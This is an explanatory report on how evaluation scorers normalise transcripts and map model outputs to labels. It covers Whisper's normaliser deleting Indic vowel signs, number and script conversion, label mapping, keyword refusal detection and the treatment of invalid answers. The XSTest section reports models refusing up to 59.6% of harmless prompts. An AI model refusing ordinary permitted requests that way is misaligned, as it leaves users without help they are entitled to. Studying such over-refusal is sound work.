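One of those steps replaces all marks, symbols and punctuation with spaces. It identifies them using Unicode, the standard that assigns a number and a category to every character in computer text. Category codes begin with P for punctuation, S for symbols and M for marks, which are characters that attach to another character. In Finnish, the dots on letters such as ä are marks, but the step doesn't remove them because the code first merges each letter with its dots into a single character, which Unicode classes as a letter.

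Indic scripts, such as those used for Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, use marks for most vowels. The Tamil syllable *ki*, for instance, is the consonant க with the sign ி added. Unicode has no single character for such pairs, so the normaliser replaces the vowel mark with a space.

Replacing vowel signs with spaces can hide transcription errors in Hindi. पानी (*pānī*, "water") consists of the letter प (*p*), the sign for *ā*, the letter न (*n*) and the sign for *ī*. पीना (*pīnā*, "to drink") has the same two letters with the signs swapped. The normaliser replaces the signs with spaces, so both words become "प न". If the speaker says *pānī* and the model writes *pīnā*, the error rate without the normaliser is 100%, from one substitution in one word. With the normaliser, the error rate is 0%, because the reference and the transcript contain the same two "words".

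Other confusions only partly disappear. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, list the most common mistakes in farmers' spoken questions to an advice service. The last three rows below apply the Whisper rule by hand to pairs from their list. (Singh and colleagues themselves use a Hindi normaliser that keeps the vowel signs.)

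| Speaker said | Model wrote | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| पानी, "water" | पीना, "to drink" | 1/1 = 100% | 0/2 = 0% |
| बीज, "seed" | बीच, "in-between" | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| खाद, "fertiliser" | खाद्य, "food" | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| दवा, "medicine" | दावा, "claim" | 1/1 = 100% | 2/1 = 200% |

In the last row the rule doubles the error rate, because दवा stays in one piece while दावा breaks in two. Over a whole text the error rate usually falls a lot, because the fragments increase *N*. In *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages*, the blogger thennal10 ran a ten-word Malayalam sentence through the normaliser and got 39 fragments. One wrong word would have added 10 percentage points to the error rate of the original sentence, but after normalisation a wrong consonant adds 2.6 points and a wrong vowel sign often adds none.

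Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization*, measured the effect on FLEURS, a multilingual speech dataset from Google. They transcribed the recordings with Whisper-small and computed the error rate with and without the normaliser, then repeated this with versions of the model further trained in each language. The table gives the fall in error rate, in percentage points.

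| Language | Original Whisper-small | Version trained further in that language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

The Malayalam rate could fall by 152.2 points because it started at 287.4%, which Manohar and colleagues attribute to many inserted words. Some of each fall is legitimate, since the normaliser also removes punctuation. The English and Finnish results suggest this accounts for about three to five points. Most of the rest in the Indic languages must come from the missing vowels and the extra fragments. The falls are smaller for the better models but still large.

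Others had noticed the problem earlier. Deepgram found it while building a Tamil model, because OpenAI's published error rate for Tamil seemed implausibly low. Deepgram sells a competing product, so it had an interest in finding fault, but thennal10's figures support its finding. For Whisper-medium on FLEURS, thennal10 compared OpenAI's published error rates in 18 languages with new ones that kept the vowel signs. The rate rose from 26.8% to 58.1% in Hindi and from 23.1% to 54.9% in Tamil. It also rose in every other language except Sindhi, where it fell by 17.4 points for reasons thennal10 could not explain.

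By then, according to Manohar and colleagues, Meta had used the code to evaluate its MMS and Seamless speech models, AssemblyAI had used it for Conformer-1, and Hugging Face had built it into its widely used Transformers library.

### Would a competent reader see the same answer?

Normalisation should make two answers match only if a competent reader would treat the originals as the same. Such a reader knows the language or subject, knows what the answers are for, and sees them before they are normalised. Deleting the comma from 1,319 passes this test, and someone checking arithmetic will also accept 18.00 for 18. Deleting vowel signs from Hindi fails it, because पानी ("water") and पीना ("to drink") both become पन, and no reader of Hindi would accept one for the other.

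An edit can pass this test in one language and fail it in another. The normaliser for the Qatar Computing Research Institute's *ASR Leaderboard*, which covers Arabic and English speech, removes Arabic diacritics. These marks mostly show short vowels, which newspapers and everyday writing leave out, so readers are used to treating the marked and unmarked forms as the same word. Removing vowel signs from Hindi would fail the test, because Hindi writers don't leave them out.

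Li and Ray had a native speaker of each of five languages compare transcripts from commercial systems with the reference and judge whether each contained a significant error, which gave 1,847 judgements. They then normalised the transcripts and counted any remaining difference from the reference as an error. They measured how well this agreed with the speakers' judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

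| Normaliser | Agreement with readers (kappa) | Share of flagged transcripts with a significant error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 19% |
| Whisper's | 0.26 | 27% |
| Language model that sees the reference | 0.53 | 46% |

On these calls, Whisper's rules mostly erred by failing to match equivalent forms, such as "Ashley dot Brown at email dot com" and "ashley.brown@email.com". The language model in the last row can fix this because it rewrites the transcript in the style of the reference. It needs the reference because "52" in a transcript could stand for "fifty-two" or "five two", and only the reference shows which. But the model can also copy the right words from the reference over a real transcription error, so that the error isn't counted. This happened with 12 of the 263 significant errors (4.6%).

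These figures slightly understate how well the normalisers work. The readers could also mark an error as minor, and Li and Ray grouped minor errors with no error, so some of the remaining differences were real mistakes that the readers thought unimportant. Each language had only one reader.

### Numbers, scripts and spellings

Several 2026 papers look for rules that would pass such a test. Numbers are the clearest case, since "twenty-five" and "25" mean the same thing. Some speech models write numbers as words and others as digits, and the Whisper code leaves both unchanged in languages other than English.

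Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, estimated how much differences in number formatting add to error rates. They used VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament that comes with two correct transcripts, one mostly with digits and one with number words. Scoring one transcript against the other gave an error rate of 1.0% in English and 1.3% in Polish. On a second Polish set, of speeches in the national parliament, the rate was 2.2%. Converting the numbers in both transcripts lowered these rates to 0.3%, 0.3% and zero. Converting the numbers in only one transcript could raise the rates instead, up to 2.9% on the national parliament speeches.

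Normalising numbers can change which system scores better. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper as usual, when it mostly writes digits, and again with a prompt that led it to write number words. Against the English reference with number words, the prompted version had a slightly lower error rate, 8.38% compared with 8.46%. After they converted the numbers in both the transcripts and the reference, the usual version had the lower rate, 7.87% compared with 8.36%. The order changed in the same way on Polish VoxPopuli. Leaving numbers unnormalised shifted error rates by up to 1 point on VoxPopuli and up to 2 on the Polish speeches.

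Language also affects how much a number counts toward the total. The year 1984 is one word in German, *neunzehnhundertvierundachtzig*, and six in French after the software splits it at the hyphens. A model that writes digits where the reference has words can therefore lose far more in French than in German for the same year.

Whisper's English normaliser converts numbers, but it makes some odd mistakes. It deletes "mm" as a filler sound, so "Width is 0.01 mm" becomes "width is 0.01". It also removes commas before it interprets a series of numbers, so "One hundred, two, one, one" becomes the single word "10211", while "100, 2, 1, 1" becomes the four words "100 2 one one". If the first is the reference and the second is the transcript, the scorer counts one substitution and three insertions. Because the reference is only one word long, a perfect transcript gets an error rate of 400%. Kacprzak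 and Fraś avoid most of these problems in their Polish normaliser by converting numbers before they remove punctuation.

Differences in script are harder to handle. A model may recognise a Hindi word correctly but write it in Latin letters, which counts as a substitution in the word error rate. *SN-WER* (Pattnayak, 2026) converts both transcripts into the script of the reference before comparing them. For Whisper on Odia, a language of eastern India, this lowered the error rate from 113% to 102%. Across five Indic languages in FLEURS, it narrowed the gaps between models by up to a relative 12% without changing their order.

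Pattnayak also checked whether the conversion hides real errors, a check that Whisper's normaliser needed. Fewer than 0.1% of distinct words became identical to another word after conversion. When Pattnayak replaced 20% to 30% of the words with wrong ones, the ordinary error rate rose by 10.9 points and the error rate after conversion rose by 11.9, so wrong words still counted in full.

The conversion works less well on the problem it was designed to fix. When Pattnayak put half the words of each transcript into Latin letters, the ordinary error rate rose by 23.4 points and the converted rate by 15.8. Pattnayak reports that the conversion removed 67% of the increase, but 67% is the share that remained, so the conversion removed only about a third.

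Whether the choice of script should count as an error depends on how the transcript will be used. Pattnayak recommends the converted rate for search, indexing and similar tasks. For subtitles or teaching materials, where viewers need the right script, Pattnayak recommends reporting the ordinary rate as well.

Spelling varies too much in Indian languages for a single standard form to work well. For *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a model's output in 22 languages. The corrected transcripts differed from the original human transcripts by an average word error rate of 20.4%. Some of this difference came from mistakes and unclear audio, but much of it was legitimate variation in spelling.

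Bhogale and colleagues therefore leave the transcript alone and expand the reference. For each word, a language model proposes permitted alternatives, such as "coloured" and "colored" or "passbook" and "pass book", and native speakers add to the list or remove entries. The scorer then accepts any form on the list. The speakers' work took 1.2 minutes per recording, half the time of a new transcription. For the best model tested, a version of NVIDIA's Canary, the new measure, orthographically informed word error rate (OIWER), was on average 6.3 points lower than the standard word error rate. Much of Canary's apparent lead over Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro was due to spelling. Under OIWER, the lead shrank from 18.1 points to 11.5, and in Tamil from 17.4 to 4.3.

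Because a lower error rate alone would not show that the method is better, Bhogale and colleagues also compared OIWER with the error rate against the corrected transcripts, which reflects what the transcribers thought needed changing. OIWER came closer to this figure than ordinary word error rate or an earlier spelling normaliser did, but was still 6.9 points too high on average. The comparison somewhat favours lenient metrics, because people correcting a text are likely to leave borderline cases unchanged.

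Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, scored the same 691,648 transcripts in 52 languages with three normalisers. The average error rate was 43.4% with the one in the popular library JiWER, 39.6% with Whisper's and 35.7% with their own. Much of their reduction comes from accepting compound words with or without a space or hyphen, which lowered the rate by up to 20 points in some languages. This seems reasonable for "bookshelf" but also merges the noun "setup" with the verb "set up", as Kuhn and Zimmermann acknowledge. They did not check their normaliser against readers' judgements, so nobody can tell how much of the 7.7-point difference from JiWER comes from no longer counting correct answers as errors and how much from hiding real errors.

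### What speech leaderboards use now

The Open ASR Leaderboard, which Hugging Face runs with several partners, uses an English normaliser that closely follows Whisper's, according to Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. On 27 March 2026, the leaderboard listed 86 systems. The top three had error rates of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%, so small changes to the normalisation rules could plausibly reorder them.

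The leaderboard's code, which Hugging Face (2022) adapted from OpenAI's, still deletes "mm" as a filler. A newer step joins spaced-out initials, so that "b b c" matches "bbc". This step would not repair "10 a.m.", which Whisper's rules turn into "10 a m", because it joins a run containing "a" or "i" only if the run has at least three characters. This restriction is meant to avoid joining ordinary words.

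The multilingual part of the leaderboard covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, so the missing Indic vowels do not affect its rankings. The code would still make the Hindi words for "water" and "to drink" identical if someone ran it on Hindi. The normaliser also has a milder version of this fault in the languages the leaderboard does cover. NVIDIA's *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) describes how it reduces accented letters to their base forms. Under the code's default setting, the Portuguese words *avó* ("grandmother") and *avô* ("grandfather") both become "avo", so confusing them does not lower a model's score.

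The multilingual code does not convert numbers either. In the March ranking, Canary-1B-v2 had an average error rate of 4.60% and Whisper large-v3 had 4.81%. Kacprzak and Fraś found that Canary-1B-v2 mostly writes numbers as words, while Whisper large-v3 mostly uses digits. The ranking uses different recordings from theirs, which may contain fewer numbers, but the 0.21-point gap is small compared with the effects they measured.

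Newer benchmarks for Indian languages have moved away from Whisper's normaliser. *Vimarsha* (2026) uses OIWER, and so does Voice of India, a benchmark of 15 languages from Josh Talks (2026) and the research group that developed OIWER. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), which covers Southeast Asia, still uses normalisation rules, but native speakers of every language checked and refined them. Singh and colleagues have not yet had a native speaker review the tables that convert numbers in Telugu and Odia, and they advise against comparing their error rates in those languages with anyone else's.

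## Mapping free text to a fixed set of labels

In column type annotation, a model is given a few values from one column of a table and has to pick their data type from a fixed list. *ArcheType* (Feuer, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on one version of this task with 27 permitted labels, including "telephone", "number", "streetaddress" and "creativework". Given a column of phone numbers, a model may well answer "phone number". Most people would accept that answer, but it isn't on the list, and changing capitals or punctuation won't turn it into "telephone", so the scorer needs label mapping to connect the two.

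### Why models leave the list

Listing the labels in the prompt makes a model more likely to use them, but the model can still output something else. It may use a more common or more specific name for the same thing, or it may start explaining. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), models had to sort security threats into the six categories of the STRIDE scheme. Some outputs described the threat without naming a category. Others used labels from outside the scheme, gave one set of labels and then a different one, or named one category and explained another. A few were blank or broke off. The study excluded all of these from its accuracy figures.

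Models give more off-list answers when the list of labels is long. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested models on 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, with all 1,000 labels listed in the prompt. InternVL3.5 gave an off-list answer for 0.9% of the images, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. With only four options, the models almost never gave an off-list answer. Between 22% and 36% of the off-list answers, depending on the model, were fragments of a listed name. About 6% of GPT-4o's off-list answers were some form of "I don't know".

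The rate of off-list answers also depends on the set-up. Feuer and colleagues picked five runs at random from their experiments with the 27 labels, and the number of off-list answers in these runs ranged from 85 to 3,960 out of 15,040.

Evaluators can try to prevent off-list answers by numbering the labels and asking the model for a number. When Kisel and colleagues tried this on 625 images, off-list answers disappeared for three of the four models, but accuracy fell for all four. GPT-4o dropped from 74.2% to 70.2% and LLaVA-OneVision from 42.6% to 7.7%. Evaluators can also compute the probability of each permitted label, as some scorers do for multiple-choice letters. According to Kisel and colleagues, this takes about 1,000 times as long as ordinary generation when there are 1,000 labels.

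### Seven ways to map an answer

The table applies seven methods to the answer "phone number", using the 27 labels from *ArcheType*. The correct label is "telephone".

| Method | What the scorer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Accepts only a string identical to a label | Nothing |
| Substring match | Looks for a label inside the answer, or the answer inside a label, and takes the longest match | "number" |
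| Dictionary | Looks the answer up in a list of synonyms | "telephone" if someone listed "phone number", otherwise nothing |
| Fuzzy match | Takes the label that needs the fewest changes of single characters | "number" |
| Nearest label | Takes the label closest in meaning, according to a second model | Probably "telephone" |
| Asking again | Runs the model again until it gives a permitted label | Unpredictable |
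| Hand-written rule | Checks whether the values in the column look like phone numbers | "telephone" |

Substring matching maps the answer "phone number" to the label "number" because the answer contains "number" but not "telephone". Taking the longest match helps with some longer answers. "A person's telephone number" contains three labels, and the longest, "telephone", is correct. But the longest match can also be wrong, as when "not an organization but a company" maps to "organization". Short labels also appear inside unrelated words, so "percentage" maps to "age". Taken literally, the formula in *ArcheType* would map an empty reply to "streetaddress", because every label contains the empty string and "streetaddress" is the longest label.

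A dictionary avoids both mistakes, but someone has to write it, and it covers only the answers that person thought of. Feuer and colleagues decided against one because they wanted a method that works on a new list of labels without preparation.

Fuzzy matching usually relies on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It handles misspellings well, since "telefone" is two edits from "telephone". "Phone number" is six edits from "number" and further from every other label, so it is matched to "number" unless the scorer sets a maximum distance. A maximum of two edits would reject "phone number" and still repair "telefone". But if the permitted labels are "correct" and "wrong", the same limit would allow "incorrect" to be matched to "correct", which is two edits away. Substring matching makes the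 same mistake because "incorrect" contains "correct".

Nearest-label mapping compares meanings instead of spellings. A second model, the encoder, turns the answer and each label into vectors called embeddings, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The scorer computes the cosine similarity between the answer's vector *u* and each label's vector *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

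and returns the label with the highest value. Suppose "phone number" has a similarity of 0.82 to "telephone" and 0.74 to "number". The scorer then returns "telephone". Now suppose the reply is "I don't know" and the highest similarity is 0.21, to "boolean". The scorer returns "boolean", because one label always has the highest value.

Requiring a minimum similarity prevents this. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which uses language models to find personal data in web traffic, corrects a label only if the similarity is above a threshold. Otherwise it discards the annotation or marks it for another query. *Label-semantics Aware Generative Approach for Domain-Agnostic Multilabel Classification* (2025) found that a threshold of 0.4 worked best overall. It improved results for Llama-2 and Mistral, probably because they wrote longer outputs with more irrelevant sentences to filter out,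 but it slightly lowered the score of the paper's own model.

Asking the model again, like the repeated attempts in *Rank4Gen*, is a new run rather than post-processing. Feuer and colleagues' software queries the model up to a fixed number of times, changing settings such as the temperature on each attempt to vary the replies. Their best-performing method combined this with substring matching. It beat nearest-label mapping and either method alone at every sample size they tried, from three to ten values per column.

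The hand-written rule in the table differs from the other six methods because it does not use the model's answer. It would return "telephone" whether the model had output "phone number", an unrelated word or nothing.

### How much mapping recovers

Kisel and colleagues measured the effect of nearest-label mapping by applying it only to answers that were not on the label list. They scored the results against corrected labels, because many of ImageNet's original labels are wrong or incomplete.

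| Model | Off-list answers | Accuracy, exact match | Accuracy, nearest label | Off-list answers mapped to a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 72.42% | 72.57% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 81.29% | 82.36% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 71.39% | 74.43% | 32% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 52.75% | 62.82% | 40% |

The last column leaves out images for which none of the 1,000 labels is right. Kisel and colleagues report higher overall shares of 31% to 44% because they count every off-list answer on these images as correctly mapped.

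Exact match understated LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by ten points and InternVL3.5's hardly at all. Most of the recovered answers probably reflect real recognition, since a random pick from 1,000 labels would be right only 0.1% of the time. But some must be partly luck. For example, ImageNet has many breeds of terrier, so a model that answers only "terrier" will sometimes get credit for a breed it never named.

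The choice of encoder also affects the score. In another test, Kisel and colleagues gave the models no list of labels, so the scorer had to map every answer to a label. Qwen3-VL's accuracy against the original labels ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and on how the scorer used it. With one encoder, the score rose from 59.3% to 68.7% when the scorer placed the text in several stock phrases and averaged the embeddings, instead of embedding the text alone.

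The mapping method can change a study's conclusion. Earlier research that used substring matching found that models always classified images worse without a list of labels than with one. When nearest-label mapping was used in both conditions, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better without the list. Kisel and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the mapping method, not the task.

Lost labels do further damage when a score combines several of them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. The software could not assign a label to 9.7% of the judgements, because fields in the output were missing or did not match. Three repairs together reduced this to 3.5%. A dictionary mapped words such as "incorrect" to "invalid". Fuzzy matching paired each judgement with its feedback even when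 the judge had not copied the feedback exactly. When a judgement's range of line numbers matched nothing, the software tried the first line alone.

Jain and colleagues used the votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with human marking for six models. With a majority vote, the repairs cut the largest error from 14.8% to 4.8%. Under this rule, feedback counted as valid only if at least eight of the 14 judges labelled it valid, so a lost vote had the same effect as a vote against. A different rule rejected feedback if at least four judges labelled it invalid. Its largest error was 2.8% after the repairs, and it barely depended on them because lost votes don't count towards the four.

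### Credit the model did not earn

Mapping can also raise a score when the answers contain no information. If a share *i* of the answers is invalid and the scorer gives each a label that is right with probability *p*, accuracy is *i* × *p* higher than if the scorer marked them all wrong.

The probability *p* that an invalid answer is marked correct is close to zero when the answer is "I don't know" and there are 1,000 labels. It is much larger when the list is short, or when the scorer assigns a fixed fallback label to every answer it can't map. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, 600 of them belong to the most common class, and the model gives 150 invalid answers. If the scorer uses the most common class as its fallback, it will mark about 90 of those 150 correct. This raises accuracy by 0.15 × 0.60 = 9 percentage points, even though none of those answers was valid. With the same fallback, a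 model that returned only blank replies would score 60%.

The nine-point estimate holds if invalid answers are equally common in every class. The gain is smaller if they occur mostly in the smaller classes, and could reach 15 points if they occur mostly in the largest class, perhaps because its label has an awkward name. With 27 equally common labels, falling back to any one of them would add only about 0.6 points.

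A fallback label that is never the correct answer, such as "unmapped", gives no credit by chance. Feuer and colleagues object that assigning this kind of label to every answer outside the label set underrates models whose answers are reasonable but worded differently. A scorer can address both concerns by mapping the answers it can match to a label and marking only the rest as unmapped.

A fallback to a real label is sometimes harsh rather than generous. In *Investigating LLM Applications in E-Commerce*, Palen-Michel, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to tag each word of a shopping query with one of 17 types, such as colour, material or price, or with "O" for none. If the scorer could not read the output, or if the model had not tagged every word, the scorer assigned "O" to the entire query. The score was F1 over the tagged phrases, so the model was counted as having missed every phrase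 in that query, but it also avoided any penalty for wrong tags.

With this scorer, Mixtral 8x22B had an F1 of 0.145 without worked examples and 0.484 with three. Some of that gain may come from the examples showing the model the output format. The scores are therefore a weaker measure of how well the model understands shopping queries than they seem.

A wrong mapping can also lower F1, contrary to a common argument for label mapping. Feuer and colleagues reason that mapping can only help, because an off-list answer would be wrong anyway. This is true of accuracy, but their own metric averages the F1 scores of the labels. If a test has 100 columns of type "number", and the model labels 80 of them correctly and never uses "number" for any other column, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. If the scorer then maps 20 answers of "phone number", given for "telephone" columns, to "number",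 precision for "number" falls to 80/100 and F1 to 0.80. The score for "telephone" stays the same, since the model had already missed those columns.

### The hand-written rules in ArcheType

The main results in *ArcheType* show how hand-written rules can decide a comparison. Feuer and colleagues built a system of the same name that selects values from a column, puts them in a prompt, queries a language model and maps the reply to a label. For one experiment they trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on a benchmark with 91 column types. They compared the trained model mainly with DoDuo, an older kind of model that chooses directly among the labels and so never gives an off-list answer.

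| System | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|
| ArcheType with hand-written rules | 85.97 ± 0.6 |
| DoDuo | 84.82 ± 0.6 |
| ArcheType without hand-written rules | 82.9 ± 0.6 |
| TURL, another older model | 78.96 ± 0.7 |

ArcheType scored 1.9 points below DoDuo without the rules and 1.2 points above it with them. The rules raised ArcheType's score by 3.1 points, more than either gap between the two systems.

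DoDuo almost certainly did not get the rules. Feuer and colleagues write that they added rules to their baselines as well as to ArcheType, but they mark every result that includes rules with a plus sign, and DoDuo's has none. Its score of 84.82 also matches the 84.8 they cite as its established score on this benchmark. The baselines that did get rules were in a separate set of experiments on models without task-specific training. Feuer and colleagues say that ArcheType overtakes DoDuo only with rules, but these results don't show which system would win if both had them.

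The rules might well have helped DoDuo too, because they do more than map off-list answers. One rule that Feuer and colleagues describe applies to columns of web addresses. The benchmark has a general label, "url", and several special labels for columns that contain only certain addresses from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages. For instance, an address that ends in "OfflineEventAttendanceMode" belongs under "attendenum". The rule checks the column for these addresses and assigns the special label.

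| Label | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| attendenum | 5% | 100% |
| statustype | 32% | 89% |
| offeritemcondition | 42% | 81% |
| availabilityofitem | 56% | 73% |
| formatofbook | 80% | 82% |
| url | 83% | 81% |

The answer "url" is a permitted and sensible label for such a column, and Feuer and colleagues argue that it is just as valid as the benchmark's answer and more plausible. If they are right, the rule makes up for a flaw in the benchmark. But the rule derives the expected answer from the column itself, so the improvement doesn't indicate whether the language model can tell these types apart.

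Some of the rules act before the software queries the model. For example, a regular expression can recognise publication numbers because they have a fixed format. In the experiments without task-specific training, the software also checked whether all the sampled values were numeric and, if so, offered open-source models only the numeric labels. These steps replace the model or change the question it gets, so they aren't post-processing of its answers. A single score "with rules" combines their effect with that of the rules applied after the model answers.

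Feuer and colleagues allowed themselves two hours per dataset to write the rules, which they considered a reasonable amount of time to spend once on a new list of labels. The limit makes the amount of work comparable across datasets, but it doesn't show which data they looked at while writing the rules.

The experiments without task-specific training seem to measure the rules' effect directly, because Feuer and colleagues give scores with and without the rules on four datasets. The next table shows the results for ArcheType with the T5 model and the average gain they attribute to the rules across all the models and methods they tested.

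| Dataset | Score with rules | Score without rules | Reported average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTAB (general web tables) | 62.5 | 60.8 | 1.3 |
| D4 (New York City data) | 84.6 (20 labels) | 74.5 (11 labels) | 7.2 |
| Amstr (old newspapers) | 29.2 (56 labels) | 25.6 (54 labels) | 3.2 |
| PubChem (chemistry) | 72.0 (20 labels) | 63.3 (15 labels) | 9.9 |

T5's scores with and without rules cover different labels. The score without rules leaves out every label that has a rule, so on D4 it covers 11 labels instead of 20. Labels with rules tend to be easy to recognise, and T5 may have done well on them without the rules. If it would have scored 95 on those nine D4 labels without rules, and it scored 74.5 on the other 11, its average over all 20 would be about 84, assuming each label is equally common. The reported score with rules is 84.6, so the rules may have added almost nothing.

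The reported gains also mix the effect of the rules with the effect of dropping the easier labels, because each dataset's figure equals the average difference between the two kinds of score over the nine combinations of model and method. The comparison with DoDuo separates these effects better, since both of ArcheType's scores there cover all 91 labels.

*ArcheType* also contradicts itself on how off-list answers relate to accuracy. The main text reports that accuracy rises with the number of answers that need mapping, while an appendix reports the opposite. The appendix has the better evidence. Off-list answers made up 5.6% of the total on D4, where average accuracy was 81.2%, and 29.5% on the newspaper data, where it was 19.7%. The other two datasets fall between these on both measures, and the one with more off-list answers again has lower accuracy. Four datasets are weak evidence of a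 general pattern, but it makes sense that models give off-list answers more often on harder questions.

### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

Safety tests often map each reply to one of two labels, "refused" or "complied". The simplest scorers look for stock phrases. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checked how well such scorers work. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts. A good model should answer the harmless prompts and refuse the unsafe ones.

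Two people labelled each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal (some refusal and some help). They agreed on 94% to 98% of the replies, depending on the model, and settled the rest by discussion. The keyword rule counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or a variation. In the table, the human figures include partial refusals.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused: human | Harmless: keyword | Unsafe prompts refused: human | Unsafe: keyword |
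|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 29.6% | 26.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% | 96.5% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 99.5% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36% | 7.5% |

The rule makes errors in both directions. It counted 33 of GPT-4's replies to harmless prompts as refusals, but the human labellers found only 21, so at least 12 of the 33 were wrong. For example, GPT-4 began a helpful reply about how to dispose of a dead hamster with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

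On unsafe prompts, the rule often missed refusals. It found 15 in the ordinary Mistral model's replies, while human labellers found 72. When Mistral was given a safety prompt, the rule counted a third of its replies to unsafe requests as compliant, but the labellers found full compliance in only 3.5%. Partial refusals explain some of this difference, but not most of it, since 87.5% of the replies were full refusals. Mistral often refused in words that were not on the rule's list. One reply began by saying that it was "not ethical or appropriate" to do what the user asked.

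Röttger and colleagues note that the keyword rule still ranks the models in roughly the right order. On harmless prompts, the order is exactly the same as with human labels. The gaps between models are less reliable. By human labels, Mistral with a safety prompt refused 10.4 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than GPT-4 did, but by the keyword rule the gap was only 2 points.

All five set-ups date from 2023, and the phrases that models use to refuse have probably changed since. A list of refusal phrases needs checking against each new model's replies, because a model that words its refusals differently will look more compliant than it is. This error improves the model's score on XSTest's harmless prompts and makes it look dangerous on the unsafe ones.

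## What happens to answers that cannot be read

Some replies contain nothing the scorer can extract or map. The model may have refused, run out of tokens or repeated the same number until the software stopped it. The scorer needs a rule for handling these invalid answers before it can compute accuracy, and the choice of rule can change the result by almost 100 percentage points.

### Five ways to treat an invalid answer

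Let *v* be the share of questions with a valid answer, *c* the accuracy on those questions, and *k* the number of options per question. Suppose a model gives valid answers to 700 of 1,000 four-option questions, and 630 of those answers are correct. Then *v* = 0.7, *c* = 0.9, and *k* = 4.

| Treatment | Expected score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | *vc* | 63% |
| Drop it from the total | *c* | 90% |
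| Guess at random | *vc* + (1 − *v*)/*k* | 70.5% |
| Ask again, up to three attempts in all | (1 − (1 − *v*)³)*c* | 87.6% |
| Repair it by hand | *vc* + (1 − *v*)*q* | 63% to 93% |

Counting invalid answers as wrong gives the lowest score. Whether a model should lose marks for its format depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Dropping invalid answers adds 27 points here, and it can add far more, since a model that answers one question correctly and returns 999 blanks would score 100%.

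With random guessing, a model that returns only blanks gets 25%. Guessing makes the score easier to compare with one based on letter probabilities, which always yield an option. It adds fewer points as the number of options grows. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) raised the number from four to ten, which cuts the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10%. With ten options, the model in the example would get 66%. Guessing also adds noise. Over 300 invalid answers, the number of lucky guesses has a standard deviation of 7.5, or 0.75 points on the final score. Evaluators can avoid this noise by adding (1 − *v*)/*k* directly instead of drawing random letters.

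The figure for asking again assumes that every attempt has the same 70% chance of producing a valid answer, and that 90% of valid answers are still correct. Both assumptions are optimistic, because a model that fails on a question once will often fail on it again.

For repair by hand, a person reads the 300 replies and records any answer each one contains. The *q* in the table is the share of these replies whose recorded answer is correct. The person should not see the reference answers while reading, or they may interpret ambiguous replies as correct.

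How unreadable answers are scored can decide whether a change to a model looks like an improvement. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable and Reliable Text Classification using Large Language Models*, had models label 800 tweets about COVID-19 as negative, neutral or positive. Further training lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 51.1% to 46.75%, but it also raised the share of outputs that were refusals or unusable text from 0.13% to 11.75%. Without those outputs, accuracy would have risen from 51.2% to 53.0%. Readers can calculate these adjusted figures because the paper reports the share of unusable outputs alongside the accuracy.

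### Dropping answers changes the test

Invalid answers are rarely spread evenly across a test. Hard questions lead to longer working, which is more likely to hit the token limit, and models are more likely to hedge on questions they can't answer correctly. Dropping the invalid answers therefore makes the test easier.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 questions above are easy and 500 are hard. The model gives valid answers to all the easy questions and gets 490 right (98%). It gives valid answers to only 200 of the hard ones and gets 140 right (70%). That makes 630 out of 700, or 90%, as before. Hard questions make up half of the test but only two-sevenths of the valid answers. If the model would also have got 70% of the other 300 hard questions right, its accuracy on the full test would be 84%. The true figure is probably lower, since the questions without valid answers are likely to be the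 hardest.

Accuracy on valid answers can also understate a model's ability if the model tends to produce unreadable text on questions it could have answered.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

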